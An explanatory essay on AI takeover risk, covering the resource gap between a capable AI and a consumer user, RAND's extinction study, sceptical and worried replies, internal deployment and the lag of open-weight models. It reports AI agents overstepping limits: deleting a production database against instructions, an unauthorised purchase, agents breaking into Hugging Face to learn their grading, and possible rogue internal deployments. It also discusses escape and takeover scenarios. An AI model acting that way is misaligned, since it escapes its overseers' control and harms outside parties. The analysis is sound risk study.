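# What a capable AI could do and what an ordinary user can do: how the gap shapes arguments about AI takeover risk

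## The premise and the argument built on it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take that control back. How likely it is depends partly on how capable AI systems become and what goals they pursue. It also depends on the computers, money, accounts, machines and human help that a system would need before it could do much in the world.

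Most people know AI as a public product, usually a chatbot on a phone or laptop. An ordinary user here means someone with such a product, a personal budget, consumer hardware and no special access. This user can get an essay or a working program from it within minutes, but not a factory, a laboratory or a hall full of AI chips. Five things separate what a capable AI could do with every means it needed from what this user can do with it: access to models, compute (the processing power that runs them), practical skill, resources acquired along the way, and physical infrastructure.

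Many people reason from that gap to a view about takeover. Noah Smith's blog post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), from the year after ChatGPT came out, is an early popular example; its subtitle is "It's just a chatbot, dude." At greater length, the reasoning from the public chatbot goes like this:

1. An AI takeover would require certain resources, such as large amounts of compute, money, access to important systems, and people or machines able to act in the physical world.
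2. An ordinary user with a capable AI lacks these resources.
3. So the realistic risk of an AI takeover is low.

Few people dispute that an AI takeover would require resources. The research organisation RAND has listed what one would need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of the danger, conceded the point in 2014 at the start of its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which says that any such scenario needs some way for an AI on a computer somewhere to gain "command over a lot of physical resources". An ordinary user lacks such resources almost by definition.

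The conclusion still does not follow, because step 1 is about what an AI would need and step 2 is about what a person at a keyboard has. To connect them, the argument must assume that the AI in a takeover would start from roughly the position of an ordinary user and stay there. People who argue this way seldom state that assumption.

People who worry about takeover reject both halves of that. AI developers, governments and large firms already have the compute, money and access, and they can put an AI system to work alongside these resources. Such a system would not start with only a consumer's credit limit, and it could gain more resources over time. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), many writers have argued that more power and resources would help an AI towards almost any goal it might have. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* includes a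 related claim in its summary of the worried position, that an AI far more intelligent than people would find power and resources easier to come by than people do. It summarises this position in order to criticise it, and lists the gaps straight afterwards. Having a motive to gain resources does not mean an AI would succeed in gaining them.

Sceptics of takeover risk have a better argument than pointing to the limits of chatbots. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people and organisations still mainly control it. They distinguish capability from power, which the word "intelligence" tends to conflate, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. Their core claim, restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal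 technology*, is that a long causal chain lies between a gain in capability and its effect on society, and that risks arise when somebody deploys the system. Kapoor made a similar case in an episode for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield real-world power.

This defence no longer assumes that the AI is in an ordinary user's position. It holds that the owners of resources would keep control of them even if the AI worked directly with those resources. That is a claim about institutions, and what someone can do with a chatbot at home is hardly evidence for or against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their picture as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A reader could accept it as the most likely future and still think the chance of a takeover is high enough to worry about.

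So two people can agree on the gap and disagree about what follows from it. The ordinary user's lack of resources is a fact about the present. Whether AI systems will work among much larger resources is a forecast, and whether they could escape the control of the people in charge is a question of cause and effect. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found that disputes about existential risk from AI come mostly from disagreements about forecasts and causes. They used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to 2026, and compared 9,182 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic argument. In 7,526 pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements and forecasts 25.7%. Claims about present facts accounted for only 19.0%, although they were 38.6% of the premises.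 The exact shares deserve little weight because language models classified the disagreements and the arguments came from podcast guests. But an earlier project in which opposed experts spent months in structured discussion also traced their dispute to causal models and forecasts.

### Capability, affordance and permission

A system's capability is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried and had the necessary means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe it as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and after someone has drawn out its best performance. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world that the system has in a given setting, such as email, a cloud account or a robot. A permission is what its operators authorise it to do with an affordance.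 Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can reach a social media site and read the posts but may not publish any. A system could also have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

A missing affordance limits a system more than a withheld permission does. A system told not to use its email account can still send email unless software stops it, whereas a system with no account cannot. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note more generally that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, so assessors must consider what it can cause as well as what the rules allow.

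A model's capability limits what it can do, and its affordances, meaning the tools and access it has, partly determine how close it gets to that limit. A model able to run a wholesale business cannot do so from a chat window where it can only answer questions. What a user gets out of a chatbot is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a disappointing result may reflect the setting more than the model. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a highly capable model can reach its limit with the tools it has.

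A test score means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls these conditions the "operational context". They include whether testers used a chat assistant or the model's raw programming interface, which extra tools the model had, the limits on text or queries, and the hardware it ran on.

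Papers use "capability" in different senses, which can mislead readers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, applies "capabilities" to the actions an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. An agent that receives a web browser gains a capability in this sense, but in Stix and colleagues' terms it gains an affordance and its capability stays the same. A sentence such as "this system lacks the capability to move money" could therefore mean that the model isn't competent enough to do it, or only that nobody has given it a bank account, a limit that can be removed quickly.

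Sienicki and Sienicki put the relationship in a schematic:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

Autonomy here is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions with little human intervention. Access is any channel through which the system can have an effect, such as a software tool, a workflow inside an organisation, or a person who acts on what it writes. According to the paper, the plus signs stand for a combination of properties, not numerical addition, and the arrow does not establish that harm will occur.

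The three terms can't literally be added, because enough capability would then make up for having no access at all. Multiplying them fails too, because a system with no autonomy would score zero, even though a person can do great damage by following the instructions of a system that never acts alone. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication because it hides such differences between pathways. In a later, fuller version, they make a system's effective power depend on its cognitive capabilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems, along with the institutions and controls around it. They don't specify the function's form or scale, so it can serve as a list of things to ask about but can't be used to calculate a risk.

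### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer trains one model and runs it in three places. Its parameters, the numbers that training fixed, are the same in each.

| Setting | Affordances | What the system can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A chat window without tools | Text on one person's screen | What that person believes and decides, and whatever the person then does with the answer |
| An agent with email and a cloud account | Messages to anyone with an address; rented servers; the ability to run code | The people and firms it writes to; the programs and data in the account; the bill; possibly its own level of access |
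| Inside the developer, with access to the computing cluster | The company's chips, code and research data | Which experiments run and how; how many copies of the model are at work; the code and training data of later models |

Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a text-only interface can have indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. But every effect depends on a person who can ignore the answer or close the window. Most people have this setting in mind when they judge takeover risk from their own experience.

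Email and a cloud account remove much of that filter. Stix and colleagues give nearly the same example, noting that a system with email can communicate with others, and that one able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An ordinary user can set up a small version of this. Stix and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator, asked only to find the cheapest option, bought it without the user's consent. The purchase was trivial, and a personal budget keeps most such errors small, but the case shows that ordinary users already have more than a text box.

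No ordinary user can reproduce the developer's cluster. Developers use their own systems inside the company (internal deployment), and Stix and colleagues class AI research and development as a high-stakes setting alongside critical infrastructure and the military. They cite the strong incentives to use AI there and the worry that AI systems that speed up AI research could set off runaway growth in capability. A developer with a cluster can also run as many copies of a trained model as the hardware allows, without repeating the training. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against counting these copies as independent experts, because they may share errors and coordinate badly.

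Access to a cluster still doesn't give the system control of an army or a power station, and the company decides what the system may do with the cluster. The example shows only that an observer who knew the model just from the chat window could describe its behaviour there perfectly and still know almost nothing about what it could affect from inside the company.

### Takeover, extinction and recoverable harm

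The resources in step 1 also depend on which outcome the argument is about. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, takeover is closest to permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to restore it. People might survive and even prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route in which institutions delegate one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, until the means of reversing the arrangement are gone. A system on that route would need authority and a central place in important institutions, but might not need its own weapons or factories.

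Extinction, in which no human remains alive, would require much more. People live all over the world and differ in how far they depend on infrastructure, so even a process that wrecked global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. One speaker in the catalogue compiled by Koçak and colleagues adds that AI systems cannot sustain themselves without human infrastructure, so a system that made civilisation collapse would fail too. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI could cause extinction in the near term, but a weaker one to a takeover in which people stay alive and keep the power stations running.

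An AI could cause severe but recoverable harm with far less than a lasting takeover would require. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in a sufficiently fragile network, a single action could start failures that spread without further help from the AI. The AI might then need only brief access to the right place, and no control afterwards. Evidence that AI could cause such a disaster is therefore weak evidence that it could take control and keep it.

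Stix and colleagues sort outcomes by severity and by how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that is easy to contain and falls below about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they adapt from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, with extinction as the main example. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and the other four ended in extinction. They excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so the tally doesn't measure how much attention writers have paid to a takeover that leaves people alive.

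## What sceptics say a takeover would require

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical study by Michael Vermeer, a RAND physical scientist, with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

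RAND's verdicts apply only to extinction, which some people who build AI do fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Others who talk about "doom" may mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society rather than extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

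The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. The warheads could not hit everyone directly, irradiate all usable farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI might still help to start such a war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study, lists three ways the team considered: a government could put AI into its nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive the people who make the decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control.

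Pathogens were harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the study could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case and could not rule it out.

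Geoengineering, deliberate interference with the climate, came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but the team concluded that mass-producing far more powerful greenhouse gases could leave none. They called this a true extinction threat that potentially falsified their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. They also noted that an adversary might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Assessing each method separately may therefore understate the danger.

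In all three cases, the authors argue, extinction would take an actor who was deliberately seeking it. They list four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

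In their view, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. If they are right, the chance of extinction by these routes is at most the chance that an AI meets the hardest of the four requirements. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An ordinary user can give an AI the objective of takeover by typing it. In 2023 an anonymous developer told a bot called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it got as far as posting hostile messages on Twitter. It had no weapons, factories or reliable human helpers.

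### The reply that control is easier than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory answered RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, which the Observatory puts at about 0.01% of the population. RAND had asked whether an AI could kill the last 0.01% of humanity, whereas the Observatory thinks killing a similar share might be enough to take control. An AI in control could cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

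That figure makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already fighting its way across their country, and the Rotterdam death toll doesn't reflect what it took to build that army. German bombing killed about 40,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, a larger share of the national population than the Rotterdam deaths were, and Britain fought on. Outside armies also helped end the occupation of the Netherlands after five years. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, but it would have to keep billions of people under control.

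The Observatory adds that an AI might not need much force. It could manipulate the media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that an AI would need capable robots when it could hire or persuade humans. This is only partly fair, because the study allows for either human assistance or capable robots, according to The Sociable, and RAND's list includes the ability to persuade people. Robots matter most late in an extinction attempt, when the human helpers are dead or have stopped cooperating. The Observatory's criticism is stronger for a takeover that left people alive, because the helpers could keep working.

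One reader commented that the reply moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Another asked for a concrete strategy that an AI could use. Both comments are reasonable. The Observatory shows that someone can accept all of RAND's conclusions and still worry about takeover, but it doesn't show that takeover is feasible. It admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

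The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent AI could use methods other than the three RAND examined. This is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it does not show how likely an unknown method is or what resources it would need.

Writers also disagree about what control is, which makes it hard to say how much easier control would be. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even authors who discuss loss of control extensively don't first establish what control is and exactly what people would lose. A government that briefly loses track of some AI agents has lost control in one sense, but it still has its courts, its army and the ability to switch off data centres.

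RAND studied loss of control separately in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Vermeer, which describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response. The exercise took the attack as given, so it could reveal problems with the government's response but not whether AI agents could carry out such an attack.

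### Power that institutions grant

RAND's list leaves open how an AI would come to control physical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions would largely decide this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They also count tools as part of human ability. On this view, better AI can strengthen the people trying to control it, so a more capable system does not automatically gain power over them.

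Sceptics who see AI as a normal technology describe a long causal chain with four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only part of this chain. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital's approval process stays the same when a model gets better at mathematics.

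Much of their evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and regulation often reinforces that caution.

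Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it harder to recruit the helpers that RAND thinks it would need. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents, but winning a debate is easier than getting someone to betray an employer or a country. The prediction also doesn't cover bribery, since someone paid well for a job that looks harmless may be acting in their own interests.

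Their case on safety also depended on control, which means limiting what a system can do whatever its goals are. Alignment, by contrast, means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In the 2025 guide they wrote that control without alignment was possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 they were less confident. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case from that summer in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

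Kapoor and Narayanan now say controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some areas, including cybersecurity.

The sceptics' original case relied on the long delay between building a system and its widespread use, during which customers, regulators and courts could react. The OpenAI agents change the argument considerably because they caused harm outside the company during a test, when customers had no chance to refuse to buy them and no hospital or bank had to approve them.

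Kapoor and Narayanan still think institutions can manage the problem. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also see the incidents as support for their view that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for society to respond. The agents hid their traces badly, people discovered them while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely.

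This is some evidence that society can respond in time, but the sample is biased because it leaves out any agents that successfully hid their activity. OpenAI also failed to prevent the incident, even though it had the expertise and the methods were known.

In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. In an undated online note, he argues that people need not check every task to stay in control, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove those points, and he thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor were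 more dismissive, arguing that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because better technical design could not overcome bottlenecks outside the system. They did admit in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened.

### Competition and the pressure to hand over control

The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces. If these groups give AI systems extensive access, it hardly matters that a hospital still uses software from the 1990s.

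Competition could push them in that direction even if they recognised the danger. Suppose two companies use AI agents for research and have staff approve every important step. If one drops the approvals and moves faster, the other falls behind by keeping them. Both might prefer that everyone keep the approvals, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Armed forces face the same problem when a slower decision could mean losing a battle.

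Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original essay that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That gives a company a strong reason for caution when it pays for its own mistakes, but a much weaker one when the damage falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Legal liability, which Kapoor and Narayanan now support, would make the company responsible for more of that damage. It would do less about a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or about governments that exempt themselves.

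The two sides also disagree about how fast people have adopted AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that surveys of doctors often count routine work such as transcribing notes. In one such survey from 2024, only about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

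The two surveys used different questions, and neither measured how much power anyone had given to AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice can still ignore it. It would be more useful to measure how often AI systems take important actions without approval, and how quickly people could withdraw the systems' permission to do so if something went wrong.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the pressure on AI companies more directly. "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows that a company can face consequences for trying to limit how the military uses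 its systems. It isn't evidence that officers plan to give their own authority to an AI, because it concerned the limits that a supplier may place on its customer.

Competition is a good reason to expect AI systems to get more access, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to take that access back. A company that removed too many checks might restore them after an expensive failure, and a government might do the same after a frightening one. Competition could lead to a takeover only if these institutions became unable to reverse course or noticed the danger too late.

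### The steps between intelligence and resources

An AI could also try to gain resources that nobody had given it. A critic within effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI takeover, has argued that popular takeover stories skip the difficult steps in doing so. In the scenarios the critic examined, by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI systems speed up scientific research, invent powerful weapons or recruit large numbers of people, with relatively little explanation of how each step would work.

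The critic doubts that more intelligence would speed up research as much as these writers expect. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without an obvious increase in the rate of scientific progress. Research also depends on experiments, instruments and earlier discoveries. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI trying to invent and build a new weapon would need materials, factories and tests, and would have to hide all of this from people who might stop it.

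Recruiting people would bring its own problems. Political and military leaders have usually relied on personal loyalty as well as money and threats. An AI that used a human front man would depend on that person, and governments could freeze its funds. The critic points out that even Vladimir Putin, with a state and an army behind him, struggles to impose his will on other countries. These obstacles don't make a takeover impossible, but a believable scenario has to include a way past them.

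A commenter disagreed, arguing that AI systems would think and communicate much faster than people and might need far fewer experiments. The commenter added that people had ruled without holding any official title. The commenter guessed that it would take between a day and five years to get from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots, and suggested that the critic might say three to ten years. Those ranges overlap, but they have very different implications for safety, because governments could do a lot in five years but almost nothing in a day.

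Recent progress has weakened part of the critique. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so extra machine intelligence can speed up some research. But mathematicians can do much of their work without factories or laboratories, so the critic's examples of the F-35 and the aircraft carrier still hold.

The critique applies most strongly to an AI that starts with very little. A system already used inside an army or a large company might not need to invent a weapon or build a factory, because it could misuse the ones it had access to. The sceptics' case therefore depends on AI systems struggling to seize resources and on institutions not giving them too many. A takeover might become possible if either assumption were badly wrong.

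### Which requirements apply to any takeover

RAND's list gives the requirements for human extinction, and nearly every item would be different for a takeover that left people alive. The last row of the table below is not from RAND's list.

| Requirement | Human extinction | Takeover with people alive |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | Necessary, according to RAND | Unnecessary; an AI might want control for some other purpose |
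| Control of key physical systems | Necessary, including some means of reaching every survivor | Necessary in some form, though influence over the people who run the systems might be enough |
| Human help and secrecy | Necessary until people can no longer stop the attempt | Help could remain necessary for years; secrecy matters only while people could still reverse the takeover |
| Survival without human maintainers | Necessary | Unnecessary while people keep the machines running |
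| Keeping control over living opponents | Unnecessary once everyone is dead | Necessary for as long as the takeover lasts |

Two of RAND's requirements, that the AI aims to cause extinction and that it can survive without people, therefore apply only to extinction. This supports the Observatory's claim that taking control would require less than causing extinction. Control of physical systems and human help matter in both cases.

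Takeover is harder than the Observatory suggests because an AI would have to keep control. People who run power stations and data centres could shut the machines down or refuse to work. An AI would have to deceive them, threaten them, replace them with robots or make society so dependent on its services that nobody dared to switch it off. In the gradual route that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, this dependence could develop without a secret plan.

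Extinction might also become easier after a takeover. RAND concluded that an AI would have to seek extinction deliberately, but it studied cases in which people could still notice the danger, move to safer places and fight back. If people had permanently lost those abilities, an AI might eventually make the world uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal. RAND did not test that possibility, so its study is better evidence about a direct attempt to kill everyone than about what could follow a takeover.

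## Which models the public can use, and how soon

The company that makes a new AI model is usually the first institution to give it access to valuable resources. Employees and their AI agents may work with the model for weeks or months before the public can try it, and the public may never get the same version. Anyone who judges AI by a chatbot is judging a model that its developer has already tested, used and restricted.

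A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually goes through the stages below. Companies sometimes skip a stage or run two at once. The last stage normally involves another company's model that has become about as capable.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Research staff, sometimes with outside testers | The company's security and access rules |
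| Internal deployment | Employees, and AI agents working on the company's code and research | The company's monitoring, and the permissions it gives its agents |
| Restricted release | Outside organisations that the developer has chosen or vetted | Terms of access, with fewer blocks on dangerous subjects than in a public version |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Blocks on dangerous requests, usage limits, and the developer's power to close an account |
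| Open-weight equivalent | Anyone who can download the parameters and find hardware to run them | Built-in safeguards, which users can remove |

### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's Mythos models went through most of these stages in 2026. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes, a secondary blog of the AI Futures Project. The public learned of it some six weeks later. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* dates its debut to the start of April, when Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, access through Project Glasswing so that they could protect their software against AI cyberattacks. Anthropic's staff kept their head start after the announcement, because almost nobody else could use the model yet.

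Ordinary users got a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the internal debut. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, but released a public version less than three months later. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive areas of biology. At the same time, in collaboration with the US government, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

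Ordinary users can suddenly lose access to a released model for reasons unrelated to what it can do. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

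Anthropic kept the two versions when it updated the models on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are again one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and all users can have it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Both cost $8 per million tokens that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, a little shorter than a word on average.)

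Fable and Mythos have the same capability, and Anthropic decides how much of it each customer may use. A refusal from Fable is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot do the task. Outside the restricted subjects, customers' access differs little. Someone at home who wants help with a program or a contract can use the same model that a large bank uses, at the same price per token.

Other models had not been released at all. While testing such models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

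Someone who followed only public products in November would have had little way of knowing this. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and mention only "recent months", so readers still can't tell from the statement how long the companies knew. The case is good evidence that public products can mislead people about what AI can do. It also fits the sceptics' view in one respect, since people at the companies and in government decided who would learn of the discovery and what to do about it.

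### Why use inside the company matters

AI companies use their strongest systems internally, where the compute and code are. Depending on its permissions, an agent there may also be able to access the model's weights, the parameters that anyone with enough hardware could use to run another copy. The risk then depends on how well the company controls its agents, which the public has almost no way to observe.

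METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust. This is a judgement about what the agents could have done, which is much weaker than evidence that they tried to take over. But the chatbot argument assumes that an AI would start from roughly an ordinary user's position, and that was already wrong for some systems in early 2026.

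Internal deployment could also matter because it affects later models. AI Futures Notes presents takeover, in simplified form, as a loop. A company uses a model internally to help develop a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise the company uses it internally and the loop starts again.

In this story the catastrophe happens after a public release, but the important mistake happens earlier, when the model doing research inside the company shapes the goals of its successor. If the research model has the wrong goals, a safety test just before the successor's release might come too late. The successor might be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or it might be so useful that the company or its government releases it anyway.

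The loop depends on AI doing most of the research and on bad goals surviving each round of training and testing, and neither is certain. The post also concedes that an AI would need to be more capable to take over directly from inside a company than after a public release, presumably because it would have fewer people, accounts and machines to work through. One commenter nevertheless guessed that internally deployed models posed a much greater risk. The company's most capable models are among those deployed internally.

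People outside the companies know little about how much of the research AI now does. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) described a METR assessment based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

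Readers cannot check most of the evidence for that. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

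METR also read a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A customer using Claude in July could not have contributed to that discussion, because it was about how much the models were speeding up research inside Anthropic.

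### How far behind the public is

General release gives ordinary users a model close to the best that companies sell. Open-weight models are a stricter measure of public access, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can change it as they like. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which are available only through their developers' services, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first matched it.

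Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. It uses an index that combines many test results, on which the gap averaged 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so if anything the lag has grown slightly.

The individual scores behind these averages are very uncertain. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April, and Epoch AI scores it at about 152, with a range from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scores 158, with an overlapping range from 155 to 166. A gap in points also doesn't convert reliably into a gap in months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

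*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, comparing models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December with a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

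A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier models, Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind on its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days in January 2025. Several flagship models were two to six months behind at release, and these figures show no clear trend over time.

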